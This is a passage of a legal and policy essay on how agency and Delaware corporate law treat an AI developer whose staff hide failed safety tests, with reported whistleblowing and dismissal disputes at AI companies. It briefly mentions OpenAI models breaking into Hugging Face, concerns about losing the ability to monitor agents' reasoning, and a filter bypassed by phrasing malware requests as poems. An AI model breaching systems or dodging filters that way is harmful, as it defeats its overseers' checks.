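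Michael added that a claim by the Navy would have been "entirely different". The staff had been working for Martin Marietta when it took on the Navy contract, so the Navy could reasonably expect them to have told their employer about any defects. The engineers' knowledge could therefore count against the company in a dispute with its customer, but not in one with the seller. An AI developer that buys a smaller laboratory should expect the same treatment. If the laboratory's engineers know about a flaw, their knowledge may not count against the buyer when it sues the seller, but it could when a customer sues the buyer.

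The opinion also deals with employees who are afraid of looking bad. The trial judge had thought a jury should decide whether the staff could reasonably be expected to report facts that would bring criticism of their own work. That would have widened the exception considerably, since most people who find a fault in something they built can expect some criticism. The Fourth Circuit upheld the result but kept Maryland's traditional test, under which the exception applies only if the agent's interests are completely opposed to the principal's.

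### A case where it did not

ChinaCast sold university courses in China, and its shares traded on NASDAQ in New York. According to the shareholders' complaint, between June 2011 and April 2012 its founder and chief executive, Ron Chan, moved $120 million of the company's money into accounts that he and his allies controlled. He also pledged $37 million of its assets to secure loans unrelated to its business. Meanwhile, he signed the company's filings and told investors that its auditors had never raised any concerns about its cash balances.

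The trial court dismissed the shareholders' claim against ChinaCast because it found that Chan, the chief executive, had totally abandoned the company's interests by emptying its bank accounts. Judge McKeown reversed the dismissal for the Ninth Circuit in *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation* (2015). She accepted that Chan had acted against the company, but the shareholders were innocent outsiders who had relied on statements he made with apparent authority. The American Law Institute defines this as the power an agent has when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal has conveyed, that the agent may act for the principal. ChinaCast had chosen Chan to speak to investors and sign its filings, so his intent to deceive counted as the company's.

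McKeown thought this would usually settle the matter in a lawsuit by investors who bought shares on the open market. A genuine plaintiff in such a case is always an innocent outsider, so in practice the adverse interest exception does not apply, at least at the start of the lawsuit. Evidence that a particular investor knew of the fraud could still change the result later.

She also relied on the fact that the company had had a chance to prevent the theft. Deloitte, its auditor, had reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and according to the complaint the board ignored the warning. The withdrawals began several months later. An AI developer would be in a fairly similar position if its directors heard that test results were not getting past managers and did nothing.

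The case is less useful against a developer whose middle manager hid a result, because Chan ran the company and spoke to investors himself. McKeown stressed that Chan was not a mid-level manager and that the board should have watched him more closely than anyone. She also cited a Wisconsin case in which a vice-president had embezzled more than $30 million, but that vice-president had signed the company's securities filings. A manager who marks a test "under review" and never speaks to investors has misled his colleagues, but an investor would still have to connect his state of mind to something the company told the market.

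### Silence that also helps the company

Most conflicted people at an AI developer fall somewhere between thieves and loyal employees with no stake in the outcome. Their knowledge should usually still be imputed to the company, because the silence that protects them also protects the company.

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its manager holds $2 million of its shares. If reporting the failed test would cut the share price by 10%, keeping quiet saves him $200,000 and saves the shareholders as a group $5 billion. He cannot protect the value of his own shares without protecting everyone else's. The company can also launch, earn revenue and raise money more easily. Under New York's legal test, he has a conflict of interest but has not totally abandoned the company's interests.

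Selling his shares soon after the launch would not necessarily change this. Refco's insiders sold theirs to the public while the fraud was still secret, and the court treated the buyers, not Refco, as the victims. In a New York case that the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reviewed in 2019, a plaintiff argued that a fund's manager must have been acting for himself because his pay depended on the fund's performance. The judge rejected the argument because the fraud had also helped the fund survive and attract investors.

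This result also has a practical justification. If equity were enough to trigger the exception, a developer could reduce what it legally knows by giving more shares to the people who run its safety tests. Nearly everyone who found a danger would then have a reason to hide it, and the company could cite that reason as its defence.

An employee who hides a result only to save face is a harder case. If the company has already cancelled the launch and a researcher still conceals the failure of a safeguard she designed, the company gains nothing, so the mixed-motive argument doesn't apply. She probably still falls outside the exception, because she has stolen nothing and the Fourth Circuit refused to extend the exception to employees who merely feared criticism. DeMott's account also supports this result, because the way a company treats people who bring bad news helps determine how much they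 fear blame.

### How a company could argue otherwise

A developer's best reply is that a dangerous product differs from false accounts. Refco's fraud helped Refco until it was discovered. A model that gives people dangerous help can injure them, drive away customers and lead to lawsuits against the developer, even if nobody ever finds the hidden test result. The developer could argue that the concealment itself causes this harm, not its exposure, so the New York court's reason for ignoring harm from exposure does not apply. On this view, the manager's concealment brought the company a few months of revenue and a much larger liability.

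Some cases support the argument. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, a New York appeals court held in *Conway v. Marcum & Kliegman* (2019) that a company's continued existence is not automatically a benefit to it, because an agent may keep the company alive to continue looting it. In *CBI Holding*, an earlier case, a federal court accepted a finding that a president had abandoned his company when he committed fraud to get a bigger bonus and keep control of it. A manager with a launch bonus is in an uncomfortably similar position.

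A developer would still find it difficult to win with this argument. The court in *Conway* let the plaintiffs go to trial but did not decide that their managers had abandoned the funds. The judges in *Kirschner v. KPMG LLP* doubted that *CBI Holding* had created a broad rule, and they described CBI's president as plundering the company. They also quoted the Restatement's comment that an action with bad results for the principal is not necessarily adverse to it. Even if a developer proved real harm, it would have to show that the manager had acted entirely for himself, and a manager who wanted the launch to succeed was at least partly trying to do his job.

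The argument is stronger if the manager knew how much damage the model would do. If he expected a disaster within weeks and wanted only to collect a bonus first, he was sacrificing the company for his own gain, and a court might find that he had abandoned it. But users and investors who had dealt with the company in good faith could still rely on § 5.04's protection, so the argument would help the company most against people without that protection, such as an outside tester who had colluded with the manager.

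### Four claims in the invented case

Suppose the manager in the invented case is hiding the failed test rather than waiting for better data, and the model launches and hurts someone. The effect of his motive is easier to see if we compare this case with one in which a rival secretly pays him to let the model fail in public and he has no wish to help his employer.

An injured user who dealt with the developer in good faith can rely on imputation in both versions. A bystander who never dealt with the developer has a weaker argument if the rival bribed the manager, because § 5.04 refers to outsiders who dealt with the principal. Either the user or the bystander may have a negligence claim that doesn't depend on what the company actually knew. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, but not for an independent course of conduct that the employee did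 not intend to serve "any purpose of the employer". The manager with shares was serving such a purpose, but the bribed manager arguably was not. The user could still sue over the company's own failure to supervise the bribed manager.

A regulator would start with the wording of the statute, which may define whose knowledge counts. If the statute leaves that to agency law, the manager's shares make no difference. Some courts, including a Maryland court whose decision Judge Michael cited, classify imputed knowledge as actual knowledge, which could matter under a rule that applies only to a company that actually knows. The outcome is less certain if the manager was bribed. A regulator that received the company's reports in good faith could argue that it deserves the same protection as a customer. McKeown quotes a Delaware judgment in the AIG litigation under which a company remains responsible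 to innocent outsiders "and the polity" even when the exception applies.

The manager's motive alone does little to prove an investor's case. His shares help explain why he would lie, but the investor still has to connect the manager's scienter to a misleading statement.

The manager's motive matters most directly in the company's own claim against him. He cannot use imputation as a defence to that claim. The Restatement imposes a general duty of loyalty on agents and also forbids them to take a material benefit from an outsider through their position. The manager with shares took nothing from an outsider and may reply that he honestly thought the launch was good for the company, a reply that is not open to the bribed manager.

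| Claim | He protects the launch and his own shares | A rival pays him to hide the result |
|---|---|---|
| Injured user against the company | His knowledge counts as the company's | It still counts for a user who dealt with the company in good faith; a bystander has a weaker case |
| Regulator against the company | His knowledge counts, unless the statute sets its own test | It probably counts, but the law is less settled |
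| Investor against the company | His knowledge counts, but the investor must link an intent to deceive to a misleading statement | The exception rarely defeats an innocent investor, who must still prove that link |
| Company against the manager | The company can sue for disloyalty; he may claim that he meant to help it | The company has a stronger claim, because he also took a secret payment |

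## How shares, careers and reputations stop a finding from moving up

A court will usually treat the company as knowing what the manager in the invented case knew, but only after someone has sued. Before the launch, the chief executive and directors can act only on what reaches them. At a large developer, a bad result typically passes from an evaluator to a manager, then to a review panel and the chief executive, and perhaps to the board. At each step, someone risks losing money, a job or standing by giving bad news to a more powerful person.

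These losses fall on different people. An evaluator who fears for her job is most likely to withhold or soften a result when she reports to her manager. Managers and safety staff who approved a test or safeguard risk their reputations when they tell the review panel that it failed. Executives own the most shares, so the share price is most likely to influence what they tell the board and the public. This is only a rough guide, because one person can have several reasons to keep quiet, like the manager in the invented case, who owns shares and also approved the safety plan.

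### Shares and options

Employers commonly grant equity that vests, meaning the employee owns it only after working there for a set time. If she leaves or the company dismisses her before then, she normally loses the unvested part. A delayed launch can lower the value of all her equity, and a quarrel with her boss can cost her the unvested part.

Options rise and fall in value more sharply than shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share is worth $100 and the fixed price is $90, using the option gains its owner $10. If the share price falls 1%, to $99, that gain falls 10%, to $9. So if a short delay lowers the share price, an employee with options can lose a much larger part of her equity than a colleague with ordinary shares.

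Most of the evidence that equity discourages reporting comes from accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) compared companies accused of misreporting their finances with control companies, and with their own behaviour in other years. The sample covered 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies, according to the trade publication CFO. The misreporting companies granted their ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of shares outstanding between the start of the violation and its discovery, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Fortune (2017) gives a smaller figure, a 14% increase in option grants during the alleged misreporting, and dates the litigation to 1996–2011. Companies that granted more options while misreporting were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

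This evidence fits the theory that managers use options to buy silence, but doesn't prove it. A company whose shares are overpriced has a good reason to pay people in options anyway, because they cost it less than cash. In a published response, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. The sample also comes from lawsuits, so it leaves out any fraud that was never discovered.

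Stock options may encourage staff to take part in misconduct as well as to keep quiet about it. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies did more to manage their reported earnings when ordinary employees' option pay rose, and that they did so more through real business decisions than through bookkeeping. It also found that neither overpriced shares nor a shortage of cash explained the pattern. The link was weaker at companies under more intense monitoring, which is encouraging for a developer that has people outside the launch team check its test results.

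AI developers differ from these companies in important ways. Accounting fraud directly inflates the share price, and the people behind it know they are breaking the law, whereas a manager who delays reporting a failed safety test may be breaking no law and may think he is being careful. AI developers also give equity to many staff for ordinary reasons, such as competing for scarce researchers, so a generous grant is not in itself suspicious.

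### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, reporting a failed test delays a launch, which lowers the developer's share price by 1%. An employee with $3 million in shares loses $30,000, and an executive with $2 billion loses $20 million. The employee also has $1 million in unvested shares, which she would forfeit if the company dismissed her. If she thinks reporting carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss rises to $130,000.

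The executive loses about 150 times as much in dollars, but the employee loses a larger share of her equity. Her expected loss of $130,000 is just over 3% of her $4 million in equity, compared with 1% for the executive. More than three-quarters of her expected loss comes from the chance of dismissal. A developer that wants to hear from her should therefore worry more about what her manager could do to her than about the share price.

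An average also doesn't show the kind of risk she is taking. She has a nine in ten chance of keeping her unvested shares and a one in ten chance of losing $1 million along with her salary. If she has a mortgage and no other savings, she might give up more than $100,000 to avoid that gamble. The executive may hardly notice $20 million, but he might care a lot about beating a rival to market.

The 1% is uncertain too. Shares in a private company have no daily market price, so a short delay may not affect their value until the next funding round, if at all. The price could also recover once the model launches. Reporting the result may not delay the launch, because the team might finish the extra trials in time. The calculation also leaves out what she and the executive could gain by preventing a disaster, which may be much larger than any of these costs.

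### Equity at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's exit terms in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, had to sign an agreement never to disparage it or risk losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. This account comes from *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger whistleblower laws and so isn't neutral.

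OpenAI's exit terms applied to departing staff, so they restricted what former staff could tell the public more than what current staff could tell their managers. But former employees are often the people most free to describe a finding that managers ignored. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Sayidali and colleagues note that the signatories objected to sweeping confidentiality terms that kept them from speaking out about the dangers they saw. According to VentureBeat, the signatories asked AI companies to adopt four principles protecting whistleblowers and critics. It is unclear whether OpenAI's exit terms ever kept a particular test result secret.

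Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and he told Axios that employees had to stay for six before their stock vested (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Coxon made broad public accusations, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what competition would lead it to do later. Mint quotes a recent Anthropic statement that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", a general commitment that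 doesn't directly answer his charge.

Coxon's resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic hid anything, but it shows that unvested shares don't silence everyone. It is harder to learn about people who kept quiet until their shares vested, because they have no reason to give interviews about it.

### Careers

An evaluator's manager usually influences her pay, promotions and projects, so he may not need to threaten her for her to soften a finding. If she has seen a colleague lose a project after raising a problem, she may describe a failed test as "worth another look" and let her manager decide what that means. Her report still moves up, but nobody above him will find it alarming.

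Employees do sometimes take much bigger risks and expose their companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported fraud cases between 1996 and 2004 in US companies with more than $750 million in assets. In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with detecting 19% of the frauds, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. The sample includes only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

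Employees who came forward generally "seem to lose from whistle blowing", according to a passage quoted by Business Ethics (2010). The main exception was those who could bring a *qui tam* suit, in which a person with evidence of false claims against the government receives part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards influenced detection without producing more frivolous suits. An evaluator who finds that a model failed a safety test usually can't expect such a reward, because the test result alone doesn't show that anyone cheated the government.

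Several recent dismissals at OpenAI may have affected what its staff expect. In January 2026 the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on the case. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised.

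Beiermeister's dismissal and OpenAI's stated reason for it are on record, but the company's motive isn't, and the timing alone doesn't prove retaliation. She was already senior enough to object to other executives, so we can learn little from her case about whether her concerns could move up. The dismissal could have a larger effect on more junior staff, because those who believe a vice president lost her job for objecting will probably expect less tolerance for themselves.

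In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted by The Indian Express in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He believed it had really dismissed him for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

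OpenAI rejected this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also cited a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, without saying what it was. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," the company said. It said it generally keeps employment matters private.

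The researchers had written to the company's leaders before this reply. In their letter, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they claimed to have coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press and warned that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

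Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute from the public evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, including safety staff. But Korbak's job was to pass information to outside investigators, and he and his former colleagues apparently don't know which exchange broke the rules. If so, the next person in his position has a strong reason to share less, even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

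In an earlier case at OpenAI, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo in 2023 about the danger of Chinese espionage and later shared it with some board members, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report. He has since claimed that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter commentary. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher in 2024 for a different reported reason, alleged leaks of information, according to a press report that Silicon covered in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

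A similar dispute has arisen at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A former engineer claims in a California lawsuit that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised safety concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His claim has not been proven so far. Laws protect employees from retaliation, but a lawsuit takes time, and an employee who wins may still have lost a job she wanted to keep.

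### Reputations

The person who approved a safeguard is often the best qualified to judge a report that it has failed, but she may also be the one who looks worst if the report is right. Suppose a safety engineer tells a review panel that a new filter blocks 99% of requests for help with malware, and the panel approves the launch on that basis. A month later, a colleague finds that 30 out of 100 requests get through if he writes them as poems.

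The engineer can honestly reply that she never designed the filter for poems. She might record the finding as a known limitation and plan to fix it in the next version. The panel would then keep relying on the 99% figure. She could do all this without owning shares or fearing for her job, and her colleagues might not question it, because they trust her to be cautious about safety.

Her colleague's finding can also embarrass the people above her. At Anthropic, the chief executive might have to contradict a Risk Report he approved a few months earlier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could have to reconsider a launch it recommended. Both companies still have a reason to correct such mistakes early, since the embarrassment will be worse if an outsider finds the flaw first.

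In the abstract of a study on fraud, Dyck and colleagues describe the reputational incentives for exposing it as generally weak, except for journalists in large cases. This finding doesn't measure how much a safety engineer fears admitting a mistake, but it suggests that she would get little public credit to offset the embarrassment.

An exchange at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how someone responsible for a safeguard can react when it fails. Researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, replied that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Times saw copies of the messages,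 so his first reaction is well documented, but his reasons are not. A junior member of his own department might have found it harder to risk annoying him than an outside company did.

Some reports stall without anyone having a conflict of interest. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private chat logs on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such flaws until Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They all responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. An overloaded inbox is as good an explanation for the delay as anyone's wish to protect their reputation.

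### Warnings that reached executives

The same New York Times report, published in September 2026, begins with a warning that did reach top executives. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed them that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

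The Times saw messages containing the employees' warnings. The employees, speaking anonymously, gave their own account of executives brushing questions aside or acting too slowly. OpenAI replied that it took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The Times notes that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The report describes a finding that got past the first handovers, after which the release date took priority. Once that happens, encouraging more employees to speak up won't help much, because the people with the power to act have already heard the warning. Even if the employees' account is right, it doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the breach, or that the executives were thinking about the value of their own shares. They may have thought that the risk was small, or that a delay would help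 a less careful competitor.

In the Reuters report in NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board, in some cases before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

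OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". According to Reuters, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. It also now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. The staff who complained about lax controls can fairly say that these changes support their complaints. The changes also show that the company can act on such concerns, although many of the complaints were years old.

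Reuters adds that tighter security could slow development and complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. A public offering would give many people at once a strong financial interest in avoiding bad news. Executives who must pass on a safety finding in the weeks before an offering may stand to lose more than at any other time. Separate rules govern what the company must tell investors and whether people who know of the risk may trade.

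### Why staff might speak up anyway

Equity could also encourage people to report, because a disaster would make their shares worth much less. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes the argument that executives with stock should be more willing to report fraud, because long-term shareholder wealth depends partly on stopping it before it gets out of control. The paper then cites evidence against this argument, including the study by Call and colleagues and a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which unrestricted stock had a negative effect.

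Suppose a disaster would halve the share price. In the invented example from earlier, the employee with $3 million in shares would lose $1.5 million, and the executive with $2 billion would lose $1 billion. The argument works only if reporting would reduce the chance of the disaster by more than 2 percentage points, to make up for the 1% fall in the share price from the delay. This threshold is the same for the employee and the executive because a larger holding increases the losses from the delay and the disaster in the same proportion.

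| Person and situation | Cost of reporting | Loss in a disaster | Smallest cut in the chance of disaster that repays the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive with $2 billion | $20 million | $1 billion | 2 percentage points |
| Employee who is safe from dismissal | $30,000 | $1.5 million | 2 percentage points |
| Employee with a 10% chance of dismissal | $130,000 | $1.5 million | About 9 percentage points |
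| Executive who can sell half his shares before the disaster | $20 million | $500 million | 4 percentage points |

The figure for the employee who might lose her job would be about 7 points if the calculation also included how the delay and the disaster would affect her unvested shares. Either way, she needs to expect a much greater benefit than her better-protected colleague does. The executive has a weaker incentive if he can sell early, so requiring executives to keep their shares for years would strengthen the case for equity.

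Equity therefore gives staff a good reason to report a danger that is likely and would ruin the company. It gives them less reason to report a 1% chance of catastrophe, even though many people outside the company might think that chance far too high. Shareholders also can't lose more than the value of their shares. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is meant for harms on that scale, where the interests of shareholders and the public differ most.

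Safety staff have another reason to speak up, because the company hired them to find problems. A red-teamer who never finds anything may look unproductive, and some researchers join a developer because they want to prevent a disaster. OpenAI describes its internal debates about safety as "often spirited and highly critical". The public record probably makes developers look worse at handling concerns than they are, because a concern that a manager quietly fixes rarely makes the news.

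However, people whose job is to find problems don't always find them. In their earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues found that people with an explicit mandate to detect fraud discovered only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the accounting reform that followed the Enron scandal, and slightly more than half afterwards. Auditors and regulators differ from an internal safety team, but the safety team's job is harder in one way, because it must criticise the company that employs it.

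In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Times reported that the company made this decision because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Executives with valuable shares evidently accepted the large commercial sacrifice. By then, though, OpenAI had already suffered the Hugging Face breach and was under close public scrutiny. The two employees who warned about monitoring had written months before the breach, when no public incident supported their concerns and the executives still had a release schedule to meet.

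## What executives must tell the board

Directors can stop a dangerous launch only if they know about the danger, and they usually depend on executives to tell them. Under § 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent "knows, has reason to know, or should know", if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's work. The Delaware Court of Chancery relied on this section when it extended directors' duty of oversight to executives in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023).

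Section 8.11 applies to all of a developer's agents, from an evaluator to the chief executive. It also covers what an agent "should know", which makes it broader than imputation. A head of testing who never runs a test she should have run may breach her own duty to the company, even though there is no result to impute.

An agent doesn't have to share a fact when that would violate a superior duty to someone else, so a researcher can keep a former employer's secrets. The principal can also decide what information it wants, which may excuse the evaluator whose research director told her not to send him the numbers. The director has a weaker excuse because he is also the company's agent, and his duty to share covers facts he should know, including the numbers he refused to read.

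In the invented case, the evaluator probably did enough by telling her manager. He then had to pass the result on. Marking it "under review" satisfied § 8.11 only if waiting for more data was reasonable ten days before the launch.

By paying the manager in shares, the developer did not agree to let him hide the failed test, though he might argue that it accepted his conflict of interest. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (§ 8.06) allows a principal to consent to an agent's conflict, but only after the agent discloses, in good faith, every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The developer knew that the manager owned shares but did not know about the test.

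### Reporting systems and warning signs

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, adds a duty of oversight. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor Allen reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without relevant and timely information. Directors must therefore make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such information to senior management and the board. Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly fail to do so, which Laster calls an information-systems claim, or who ignore the system's warnings of wrongdoing, which is a red-flags claim.

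Directors may still trust their staff. Allen read an older case, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, as protecting boards and senior officers who assume that employees are honest, unless they have grounds to suspect deception. A board that receives regular safety reports from a head of testing doesn't have to rerun her tests. It has less excuse for relying on those reports if another employee has warned it that she leaves out the failures.

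*Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026), an article by lawyers at the firm Akerman, cites two later decisions that raised expectations of boards, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) on food safety and the Boeing shareholder case (2021) on aviation safety. According to the article, these cases mean that a board can't remain passive about a "mission-critical" risk, one that is central to how the company operates or makes money. If the board has no organised way of overseeing that risk, shareholders can argue that the lack of one is itself the breach of duty.

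A dangerous flaw in an AI developer's main model seems to qualify, since the model is what the company sells. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that no final Delaware decision has applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance, but they expect the courts to apply the existing principles unchanged. Petrin also thinks existing duties are flexible enough for AI but considers their details unsettled. A developer's directors can therefore be fairly confident that they have an oversight duty, but much less confident about how many failed tests executives must report to them.

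The board's records are likely to be important evidence, because shareholders can demand certain company records before they sue. According to Coleman and colleagues, minutes that record only an update from the chief technology officer, with no action taken, give directors no protection. They recommend minutes that show directors asking about specific problems, such as a backlog in checking models, and setting a deadline for written answers. They also want boards to put in writing which findings a committee must escalate to the full board.

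In the hypothetical case, such a rule could require managers to report any result above the company's limit within two days, even if they were still reviewing it. The manager could continue his review, but he couldn't use it as a reason not to tell the directors. If the rule let him finish the review before reporting, he could delay the report indefinitely without breaking the rule.

### An officer's duty to report upward

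The McDonald's case tested whether officers, the senior executives who run a company, share the directors' oversight duty. David Fairhurst was the company's global head of human resources from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had allowed a culture of sexual harassment to develop, that his department had ignored complaints, and that he had committed several acts of harassment himself. Workers filed two rounds of coordinated complaints with a federal agency, then walked out in 30 cities and later held a one-day strike in 10. According to the shareholders, he did not report the problem to the directors.

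In January 2023, Laster rejected Fairhurst's argument that only directors owed a duty of oversight. He noted that a board typically meets six to ten times a year, whereas officers are at the company every day and are far more able to spot trouble. The Delaware Supreme Court had already held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. Officers are also agents, so § 8.11 gave Laster another basis for the duty. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information for the board and, when they see a red flag, "address or report upward".

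An officer's duty is usually limited to his or her own area. At an AI developer, the head of safety, not the chief financial officer, would normally have to deal with a failed safety test. The chief executive's area is probably the whole company. Laster allowed for exceptions, such as a red flag so prominent that any officer might have to report it. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law also can't dismiss it as "not in my area".

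The manager in the invented case probably isn't an officer, so he owes the company the general duty in § 8.11 but not this oversight duty. If he tells the head of safety about the 8 dangerous answers, she must either deal with the problem or report it. She could deal with it by postponing the launch until the model passes. If the chief executive overruled her, she might have to go to the board. Laster wrote of reporting to "more senior officers or to the board", so telling the chief executive might ordinarily be enough. That defence would be weaker if she knew that the chief executive was hiding the result from the directors.

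### Why most of these claims fail

A plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that an officer or director consciously failed to try to set up a reporting system or consciously ignored red flags. Gross negligence is not enough, even though in Delaware corporate law it means something close to recklessness.

Suppose the head of safety sees the result, orders 1,000 more trials and wrongly expects them to finish before the launch. She has made a mistake while trying to deal with the problem. A court could much more easily infer bad faith if she instead removed the result from the board's briefing because it might delay the launch.

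A red-flags claim also requires evidence that the fiduciary knew of signs of corporate misconduct. That can be hard to meet in AI safety cases, because a developer may break no law by building a model that fails an internal test. Under *Caremark*, the board's reporting system should cover business performance as well as legal compliance, so directors can't ignore safety altogether. Still, a plaintiff would have an easier case if the developer had broken a reporting statute or misled its customers about the test.

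A shareholder who can allege bad faith may still not be allowed to sue, because the claim belongs to the company and the board decides whether to bring it. To sue on the company's behalf, the shareholder must first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be futile because the directors could not consider the request impartially.

The McDonald's shareholders had not asked the board to sue Fairhurst. They argued that nine directors couldn't judge the claim against him impartially because they faced closely connected claims themselves. On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors. According to Paul Weiss' memo *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*, the shareholders had criticised how the directors responded to the red flags without alleging facts that showed bad faith. Sidley's memo *Court of Chancery Dismisses Director Oversight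 Claims Related to Mission Critical Risk* shows that shareholders must still show bad faith even if they call a risk mission-critical.

Once those claims were dismissed, the shareholders had no remaining basis for arguing that asking the board to sue would be futile. So the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too, in an order issued the same day. The case that established an officer's oversight duty ended without a judgment against anyone.

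The duty is more useful to people who can sue without the board's permission. A new board can bring a claim against an officer who kept its predecessor uninformed. So can a bankruptcy trustee, who takes over a failed company's legal claims. Laster cites *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010) on an officer's failure to share information. The court in that case required either disloyalty or gross negligence, so a claim framed as a failure to share information may not need proof of bad faith.

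*Tower Air* (2005) is the case that most resembles a dispute over a hidden safety finding. A trustee's complaint alleged that an airline's director of safety told its officers about problems with aircraft maintenance, and that they did nothing. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim proceed. "Lives are on the line," the judges wrote, and they thought only bad faith could explain such passivity. But they were "less sure" about the officers' alleged failure to report the problems to the directors, and did not decide whether that was also a breach. The case therefore gives clearer support for a claim against an AI executive who ignores a dangerous result than for a claim against one who responds to it without telling the board.

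### Fraud on the board

Delaware lawyers call it fraud on the board when an executive with a personal stake hides a material fact from the directors to get a decision from them. The usual examples, *Macmillan* (1989) and *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), involved the sale or merger of companies. Suppose a chief executive is negotiating a merger, and an investor on the other side has privately discussed with him a much larger pay package after the deal. If he doesn't tell the directors, they may approve a low price without realising that their negotiator had a personal reason to accept it.

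An executive who hides a failed test before a launch deceives the directors in a similar way. He has a stake in the outcome and knows something that could change their minds. Neither the duty in § 8.11 nor Delaware's duty to speak is limited to mergers. In a 2009 Delaware case about the insurer AIG, shareholders accused two senior officers of helping the chief executive inflate the company's value by billions of dollars. At an early stage of the case, the court found it reasonable to infer that the two "chose to conceal their knowledge, despite having a fiduciary duty to speak". They should have told AIG's independent directors. Both men were also directors, so the case doesn't settle what an officer without a board seat must disclose.

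There is also good reason to doubt that a court would treat a launch like a merger. A board normally votes on a merger, so an executive's silence can distort that vote. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally decides on a release, and the board may never vote. If it doesn't, an executive who hides a result deprives the directors of a chance to intervene but does not trick them into approving anything.

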